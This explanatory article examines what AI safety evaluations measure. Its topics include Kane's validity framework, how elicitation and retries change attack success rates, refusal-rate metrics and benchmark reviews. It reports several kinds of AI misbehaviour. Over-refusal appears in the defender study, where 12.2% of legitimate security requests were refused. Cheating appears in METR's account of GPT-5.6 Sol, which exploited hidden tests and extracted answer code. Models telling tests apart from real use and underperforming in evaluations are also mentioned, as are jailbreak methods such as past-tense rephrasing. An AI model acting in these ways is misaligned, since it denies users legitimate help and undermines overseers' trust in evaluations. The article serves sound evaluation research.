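# What AI safety evaluations measure and what follows for deployment

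## What a safety evaluation is and what is concluded from it

An AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI model that helps people judge its potential for harm. It may examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards (the measures that stop or limit harmful use) prevent. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run others. Each test produces a result, such as a refusal rate, a benchmark score or a count of harmful acts, which holds for the conditions of that run. People then use the result to make claims about risk. The broadest claim, that it is acceptable to release the model to the public, needs more support than any single result can give.

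An invented example shows where the extra support comes in. An evaluator sends a chat model 520 requests for harmful help, and a grader marks none of the 520 replies as harmful. From this someone might conclude any of the following:

1. The model refused these prompts.
2. It refuses requests of this kind.
3. It will refuse them in use.
4. It is safe to release.

The result in all four cases is that the grader marked none of the 520 replies as harmful. Even the conclusion that "the model refused these prompts" goes slightly beyond this result, because it assumes that the grader missed no harmful replies and that all the harmless ones were refusals. A reply can also be harmless because the model misunderstood the request, or because it tried to help and got the chemistry wrong.

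The claim that the model refuses requests of this kind also covers prompts that were not in the test. It depends on the 520 test prompts being representative and on the developer not having trained the model on them. If the developer later finds that the prompts had leaked into the training data, the count is still zero failures out of 520, but the claim loses most of its support. Even without a leak, zero failures in 520 prompts is compatible with a low but nonzero failure rate.

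In real use, some people try to get around a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes research in which a harmful request got past a model's safety training after researchers rephrased it in the past tense. Users also split a request into smaller steps, or ask in a language that was rare in the training data. If the 520 prompts were all blunt requests in English, the test did not check whether the model still refuses when users try these methods, and the conclusion "it will refuse them in use" assumes that it does.

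Whether a model is safe to release depends partly on things that no refusal test measures. The model could give dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an honest question. Its safety also depends on who can use it, for what, with which tools and permissions, at what scale and behind which safeguards. Someone also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and adding more prompts to the test would not settle that.

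### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluators may see no harmful replies for several reasons. The model may lack the information needed to give a harmful answer, it may be able to give one but refuse, or it may start to answer and have the text blocked by a separate filter before the user sees it. Evaluators need different tests to tell these cases apart.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the evaluator makes it try. If the model refuses a task, the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model could have done it. Evaluators therefore use careful prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to get around refusals and underperformance, a process called elicitation. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats on a task it could finish honestly. A safeguard evaluation tests protections such as trained refusals, blocking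 classifiers and account checks. It usually needs an attacker, because a safeguard that stops people who ask directly may fail against people determined to get past it.

The 520-prompt test is a light safeguard evaluation, because it tested the model's refusals with fixed prompts and nobody tried to break them. One could also read it as a propensity evaluation, because a trained refusal is a tendency of the model as well as a safeguard. It is not a capability evaluation under either reading. This matters most for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards of such models more easily, as Bengio and colleagues note. Once the refusals are gone, the model's capabilities are what matter, and the 520 replies contain almost no information about them.

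In an explainer for policymakers, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations differently, into model safety evaluations, which examine only a model's outputs, and contextual safety evaluations, which examine effects on people's behaviour and decisions and on connected systems. With contextual evaluations, the guiding question changes from "is the model capable?" to "is the model useful?", in this case to someone with bad intentions.

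CSET considers the concern that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. An evaluator can use biology benchmarks to test whether the model can produce technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents. To test whether this ability would help a bad actor plan, the evaluator measures whether people with the model develop a plan faster than people without it. A high benchmark score does not establish that the model would help with planning, because the same information may be easy to find with a web search.

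CSET classes uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model, as contextual evaluations. It also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's guardrails. These tests come closer to the harm but are harder to control, because a tester's expertise, teamwork or even mood can change the outcome. They still measure proxies, since nobody carries out a biological attack to find out whether a model helps with one. The evaluator instead records planning time or the quality of a plan, and someone has to infer from that whether the model would help with an actual attack.

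### Four inferences from performance to decision

Educational testers faced the problem of getting from a score to a decision long before AI evaluators did. An examination board, for example, watches a candidate for an afternoon and has to decide whether to license her. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, proposed that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. In his approach, whoever proposes the use writes out the inferences that lead from the performance to the decision and looks for evidence on each of them, with more ambitious claims needing more evidence.

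Kane distinguishes four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, defines scoring as the step from an observation to a score, generalisation as the step from the score to performance in the test setting, and extrapolation as the step to performance in the real world. The fourth inference, which the guide calls implications and others call decision, is the step from the score to an action. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a recent medical example, applies all four to a test of how well people set up and dock a surgical robot. The table lists its evidence alongside the evidence an evaluator might seek for the invented refusal test.

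| Inference | Surgical robot test | 520-prompt refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Raters tick yes-or-no items with written definitions | A second grader re-marks a sample of the replies |
| Generalisation | Independent, blinded raters agree with one another | The model meets fresh prompts from the same source |
| Extrapolation | People work on a functioning robot, on content from expert practice; scores agree modestly with an established measure of skill | Attackers reword the requests; the developer watches real traffic |
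| Decision | Enough for feedback in training, not yet for accreditation | Evidence on access, other safeguards and likely consequences |

In the bottom row, the same scores are good enough for one decision but not for another, even without any known fault in the checklist. One reason is that the stakes differ. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback*, on a simulation test for cardiology trainees, includes consequences for patients and society under this inference. A decision to release a model likewise affects people who never use it.

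Kane's order also breaks the large question of whether a model is safe into smaller ones that can be answered with different evidence. These are how the run produced the score, whether the score represents the property in the claim, whether that property appears in real use and in what people do with the model, how much risk remains, and what a given release would add to that risk. An error in scoring undermines every later step, but sound scoring still leaves the later questions unanswered.

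Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the idea into a formula for machine-learning benchmarks:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, I is the desired inference, and A is the set of assumptions that must also hold. For a given measurement, a stronger inference requires more assumptions. For the modest inference to unseen cases from the same source, the paper gives three conditions that together suffice: the test data are independent of the models, the items are drawn independently from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The single-distribution condition fits safety tests poorly because harmful requests come from no fixed population, and an attacker chooses the next wording after seeing the last one fail.

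Freiesleben and Zezulka also suggest that when an assumption turns out to be weak, evaluators should narrow the inference until the evidence supports it. For example, an evaluator who sent only English prompts may still be able to draw conclusions about how the model responds to English prompts.

A further difficulty arises when different people supply the evidence for different inferences. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences may not form a well-supported chain when combined. For example, one team might test a base model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, while a law firm uses a product that searches for sources and writes memos, and checks the memos after its lawyers have reviewed them. Both studies may be sound, and both concern "legal reasoning". But the firm has measured its own procedure directly,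 so the benchmark may contribute nothing to the firm's conclusion.

This mistake has happened in practice. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation that Reynolds cites later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds grants that Kane's framework has room for the problem. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, and Reynolds replies that one must first establish that the links form a chain. The paper is therefore more a warning about practice than a new theory, but the warning fits safety evaluations well. The developer tests "the model", but the public may get a product with search, memory and different instructions that is also called "the model".

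### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. On Kane's view, both terms are shorthand for claims about a particular property or setting, because a test can have construct validity for one property but not another, and a result can hold in one setting but not another.

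Reynolds explains the difficulty about properties with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", if that word means either green and examined before some future date, or blue and first examined after it. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, "refuses harmful requests" fits the 520 replies, but so may "refuses requests that contain alarming words" or "refuses requests worded like its training examples". These descriptions predict different responses to a harmful request in mild language. A handful of prompts in a different style might therefore distinguish between them, even though another 5,000 in the same style would not.

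External validity can fail even when a test measures the right property. A test may accurately measure how readily a model refuses in single exchanges, but the model may refuse less readily over a long conversation or once it has tools. Reynolds makes a corresponding point about capabilities: good evidence that a model can reason does not show that lawyers will catch the errors of a product built on it.

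### Evaluations as experiments

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) takes much the same position. She recommends that readers of safety evaluations ask two questions from her graduate-school journal club: what was actually measured, and what claims does that support?

Batalis's main example is a Western blot, which measures how much of a given protein a sample contains. Treated cells contain less of protein X than untreated ones, and the researchers conclude that the treatment suppresses its production. But the blot doesn't show why the amount is lower, and the cells may be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. She also describes a hypothetical drug that slows growth in two lines of lung cancer cells but not in two non-cancerous lines. Other lung cancer lines might respond differently, and in an animal the drug might never reach the tumour.

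She finds the same pattern in tests of AI and biology. Spotting errors that evaluators planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help a user work out why an experiment failed. Multiple-choice scores raise a similar doubt, since many people who could not name the capital of Laos unprompted would pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome.

Batalis does not intend this as a criticism of the evaluations. A result can be sound, as the blot was, without supporting a broader claim. Knowing exactly what a result does and does not support helps researchers choose the next experiment, in this case one that separates production from breakdown. In arguments about safety evaluations, showing that a claim goes too far can seem to discredit the test, and defending the test can seem to support the claim.

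Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and this is one reason they think testing before release has become less reliable. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Part of the gap comes from benchmarks that measure the named capability poorly, and part from failures that no tester thought to look for. A model can also become less reliable with little change in its benchmark scores. In one study they cite, models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts.

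Test results can overstate or understate what a system will do in practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, since real tasks are messier than test items. For dangerous capabilities, the worry is that a test could miss what a model is able to do, because models have sometimes underperformed in experimental evaluations. Readers therefore cannot correct for the difference by lowering every score.

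## How a score depends on the way the test is run

A test score, such as the zero harmful replies out of 520 in the invented example, applies to a particular combination of model version, elicitation, number of attempts, scoring rule, safeguards and harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test). Changing the harness or the scoring rule, for instance, can change the score substantially even when the model stays the same.

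### One model, several scores

Model versions with similar names can perform very differently on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test hacking ability. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break in on every attempt, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12. Sol's failures therefore don't show that OpenAI's models in general cannot get into this network.

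The harness can matter almost as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract puzzle environments that a model has to work out as it goes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot use. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with rivals on the same harness. In a test of a dangerous capability, the higher score may be more informative, because a skilled user would also look for the harness that gets the most out of the model.

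Elicitation includes even minor settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 chat models, repeating each request 49 times at each of 49 settings. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more of the requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, and 49 tries were often enough for one success.

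Testers also differ in elicitation, which is how much of a model's capability they bring out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about developers' reports, notes that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards at release), says that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. The tests differed, so elicitation is only one possible explanation.

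More attempts raise a score even if nobody improves the attack. Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests on the first try. When Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each request 50 times at a high temperature, the model complied with 83% of them at least once. They did not reword the requests, but they did use a different judge, which may account for a little of the gap.

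### The scoring rule and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). It had set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

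METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It tries out harnesses on a small development set, then gives the model six runs at each task in a larger test set. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

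Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, predicted success is 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

METR had to decide what counted as success, because Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

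The same set of runs gives very different horizons under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure can understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task without cheating. Counting it as success can overstate the model's ability, because finding the answer in hidden source code does not show that the model could have written the program. It also produces an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its task suite unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, and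 so with little evidence of where the curve should fall. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour figure follows METR's standard rule, but it is not a safe default because any cheating run METR missed would count as a success. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

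The choice of rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put their historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. Despite that range, METR could still judge that the model was an improvement in line with the trend. By comparison, changing only the scoring rule changes the estimate for Sol more than twentyfold.

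A time horizon is meant to measure a model's capability, not its propensity to cheat. When a model cheats or refuses, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Telling the model more firmly not to cheat might recover some of the missing data, but the new horizon would then describe its performance under the new instructions.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements and on Sol not departing sharply from that trend.

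A model's time horizon depends on the curve used to convert its successes and failures into hours. METR's method assumes that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

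METR also enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can let the suite measure higher levels of ability, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats.

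### When attack success rates are comparable

Tests of safeguards often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this is the share of goals achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing site, although it is usually described as the share of attacks that got the model to do something it shouldn't. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides which attacks succeeded. An attacker may try many times to reach one goal, and studies differ in how they turn those tries into a single success or failure.

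They argue that two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if two conditions hold. First, it must make sense to compare the underlying quantities, which they call conceptual coherence. Second, each rate must validly measure its quantity. Larger samples do not help if the studies measure different things or the judge makes systematic errors.

One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. For the established attack, the researchers optimised a suffix for each request over 500 steps and then sampled one reply. For their own, they sampled 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. Chouldechova and colleagues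 liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

The number of tries makes such a difference because small chances add up. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

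Retries can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator gives two hypothetical models the same 100 harmful requests. Model A always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80. Model B has an independent 10% chance of complying with each request on every try. With one try per request, Model A complies with 20 requests and Model B with about 10, so Model B appears safer. With ten tries per request, Model A still complies with only 20, while Model B complies at least once with about 65.

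| | One attempt per request | Ten attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% |

B looks twice as safe as A when the attacker gets one attempt, but with ten attempts, the expected success rate of attacks on B is more than three times that of attacks on A. The one-attempt figure is more relevant if a service suspends an account after the first flagged request, and the ten-attempt figure is more relevant if attackers can try again.

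Real models can show a mix of these patterns. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These were ordinary tasks, not attacks, but they show why an average success rate isn't enough to predict how much a model would gain from retries.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack seem more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's refusals, with about 50 tries per request. The best reached 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat, and most were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues came close to that best result, with 83%, by repeating the plain requests. The two studies used different judges, so the results can't be compared exactly, but a new jailbreak tested with many tries should at least have to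 beat plain repetition.

Even when two studies count attempts in the same way, the judge can distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the judge makes different mistakes on each system, so the measured rates are 46% and 60% on average. This would happen if each system gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, and the judge flagged 38 harmful and 8 harmless ones from the first system, but 45 and 15 from the second. Researchers have found that judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. An evaluator therefore needs to check the judge's errors separately for each system.

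The argument does not apply to red-teaming that looks for examples of failure without estimating a rate, since a single successful attack shows that a weakness exists. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also objects that the diagnosis is only qualitative, with no estimate of how large the gap in the evidence is or when more data would close it. Still, the worked examples show that a reader cannot safely rank two systems by their attack success rates without knowing how many tries each test allowed and how well the judge performed.

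### Results with and without safeguards

Pre-mitigation evaluations test a model without its safeguards, to estimate how much it could contribute to harm if someone bypassed them. Post-mitigation evaluations test it with the safeguards in place. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI argued for publishing both.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge but mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have rated the two about equally dangerous. Google's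 Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time but scored only 45% on knowledge, so the compliance test alone would have grouped it with o1, even though o1 would be more useful to someone who removed the safeguards from both.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the knowledge scores stand in for a proper pre-mitigation test. They describe the study as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

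They also surveyed what developers had disclosed about models of that period, and found that most reported results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude, without clearly defining the term, and did not report results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Meta said only in general terms that it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1. Alibaba published basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

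OpenAI has since given outside evaluators more access to its models. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, and AISI ran its hacking test on OpenAI models without the cyber guardrails of the public versions. Bowen and colleagues had recommended similar access for government institutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 were therefore achieved without those guardrails, so they don't show what a member of the public could get the model to do. AISI also stressed that its results show the models' minimum capabilities, since further elicitation might bring out more.

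In the passages of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and that it adjusted the model's refusals in response. A jailbreak result from before that adjustment does not describe the released model. OpenAI also plans to offer a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of approved users. "With safeguards" can therefore mean more than one thing even for a single model, and a refusal rate for the public version would not apply to theirs.

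## Whether the test measures the property named in the claim

Two teams can run the same test in the same way, get the same score, and both fail to measure the property named in the claim. Suppose a developer wants to say that a model is "safe with users in crisis". Nobody can measure that directly, so an evaluator has to define it, write prompts, decide what counts as a good reply, find a person or a model to grade the replies, and turn the grades into a number. Any of these steps can cause the test to measure something else.

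### From a property to a number

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes criteria, such as arithmetic accuracy, which can be measured directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which can't. Whether a model refused a given prompt is close to a criterion, but "safe with users in crisis" is a construct, and someone has to say what it includes.

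In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a developer of a mental health benchmark said that clinical psychiatrists had struggled among themselves to identify harm. He ran training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to bring his expert graders closer to agreement. Another developer said that this kind of agreement, or reliability, is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For example, graders could agree perfectly when applying a rule that passes any reply containing a helpline number, even if the rest of the reply is harmful.

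The choice of prompts matters because people at risk often don't say so directly. The press release *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), from mpathic, a company that works with AI labs, reports that leading models did fairly well in conversations about suicide risk, but that all of them did worse in conversations about eating disorders, where they missed subtler signs of crisis. A test that used only open statements of distress would probably not have exposed this weakness.

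Graders introduce errors of their own. An AI judge may pass a reply because it includes a warning, even when the reply also contains harmful information, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A developer could raise a model's score by training the model to add warnings. Also, if the test counts only passes and failures, a brusque reply and a reply that encourages self-harm each count as one failure.

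### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. It is easy to compute, and for some requests it is close to the property people care about. For example, a model should do little other than refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. For other requests, a refusal may be the wrong response.

Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. Anthropic uses the term only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for capability tests. The inputs include harmful requests and innocent ones where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

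In conversations about suicide and self-harm, a model that refuses every question could get a perfect refusal rate without offering any support or directing anyone to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's post: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests while withholding the operational details that would make harm easier.

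It therefore recommends measuring both harmful compliance, when a model helps with a request it should have refused, and needless refusal, when it turns down a harmless one. If an evaluator reports only one of these rates, a useless model can look perfect. A model that refuses everything has no harmful compliance but turns down every harmless request, while a model that answers everything has no needless refusals but helps with every harmful request.

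The table compares two invented models on harmful requests, on harmless requests about similar subjects, and on conversations with a simulated user in crisis.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 94% |
| Harmless requests answered | 60% | 95% |
| Average of the two, equal weights | 79.5 | 94.5 |
| Average with 90% of the weight on refusals | 95.1 | 94.1 |
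| Crisis conversations with support and a pointer to human help | 8% | 82% |

Model C ranks as safer by refusal rate, but Model D ranks as safer by the equally weighted average. C ranks as safer again if refusals get more than seven-eighths of the weight. The right weight depends on how bad it is to answer a harmful request compared with turning away an honest user. Neither average shows how differently the models treat people in crisis.

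Benchmark builders have started to combine the two errors in this way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, weighting the refusals more heavily. The index begins with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This makes refusal a fairer measure of the right response, but it also limits the index to a narrower claim than the word "safety" suggests.

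Needless refusals also occur in real interactions. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 interactions from a competition in which American students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, yet 12.2% ended in outright refusal. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening systems (closing off ways to attack them), 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs. These refusals would have raised a model's score on a benchmark that counts every refusal as a success.

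Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused as requests without them, even when the user said the work was defensive. This fits the earlier suspicion that a model may be reacting to alarming words rather than to harm, but doesn't prove it. Requests with those words may also be riskier to answer, and a model cannot check who is asking. A developer might accept some of these refusals to avoid helping attackers, but would first have to measure them.

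### Designing the test around the right response

Much of Anthropic's design advice is about making sure that every step in designing a test addresses the same property. Anthropic advises evaluators to decide what behaviour they are asking about before they build the test, and to have subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, pick realistic situations and say what a good response would be. The psychiatrists' disagreement suggests that this will sometimes produce several defensible scoring rules, in which case an evaluator can report how the score changes between them.

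According to Business Standard, Anthropic separates observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change altered its behaviour. If a developer adds crisis training and the new model scores 90%, the result is observational. To attribute that score to the training, the developer needs to know how the same model would have scored without it.

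A safety test often needs to cover a whole conversation rather than a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a user who works towards a romance scam by asking how to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can differ on each run. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

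This is closer to real use than a fixed list of prompts, but it makes the score depend on the length of the conversation, much as an attack success rate depends on the number of tries. The simulated user is another proxy. A model playing someone in distress may state its feelings more plainly than a person would, which would make the test too easy, the same problem that the eating disorder results illustrate.

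Leaked prompts, cheating and the format of the questions can distort the score on even a well-chosen scenario. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. If reordering the options changes the score, that is a sign that the test is partly measuring the format.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

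In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and coded which risks each one covers, how it quantifies them, and how it connects its measurements to the world. They found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. Only two look for risks that nobody had anticipated.

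For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Just 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

Yu and colleagues also show how a refusal rate can mislead about exposure to harm. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

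calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and take the prevalence of each category from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from their formula and inputs.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
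| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | About 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | About 9,000 |

For the last two categories, the paper gives about 11,500 and 1,200 instead, which do not follow from its formula and look roughly swapped. With either set of numbers, exposures differ by a factor of several hundred or more, even though all the refusal rates exceed 80%. The corrected figures also change which category is worst. The model refuses requests about violence least often, but it lets through about six times as many requests for sexual content because users make them much more often.

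The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test prompts, and it treats every failure to refuse as equally harmful. Eleven failures on self-harm could easily do more damage than thousands on sexual content. The calculation also counts every refusal about self-harm as a success, an assumption that Anthropic rejects for people in crisis.

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses beyond safety. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. About half set out to measure something with a vague or contested definition, and only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The review advises benchmark builders to first define what they want to measure and to keep unrelated skills out of the score. For example,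 a model that reasons correctly but gets the required output format wrong should not lose marks for reasoning.

Both reviews cover published benchmarks, which may not be what developers rely on. Industry participants interviewed by Li and colleagues said they based consequential decisions on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One participant thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another had posted a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but didn't know whether anyone used it.

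Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, too few to show how common these practices are. They recruited them through their own professional networks and social media, and four worked in industry at the time. An older count, however, suggests that many benchmarks go unused. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluators had used only 12 of them on state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

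The interviews also raise a problem that better statistics won't fix. Some developers saw disagreement between graders as an obstacle, while others saw it as information, because people do differ about what is harmful. One pointed out that stereotypes vary between cultures. If an evaluator trains graders until they agree, or drops the items on which they differ, the score becomes more consistent, but a claim about safety in general may then rest on only the clearest cases.

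### How a narrow score becomes a broad claim

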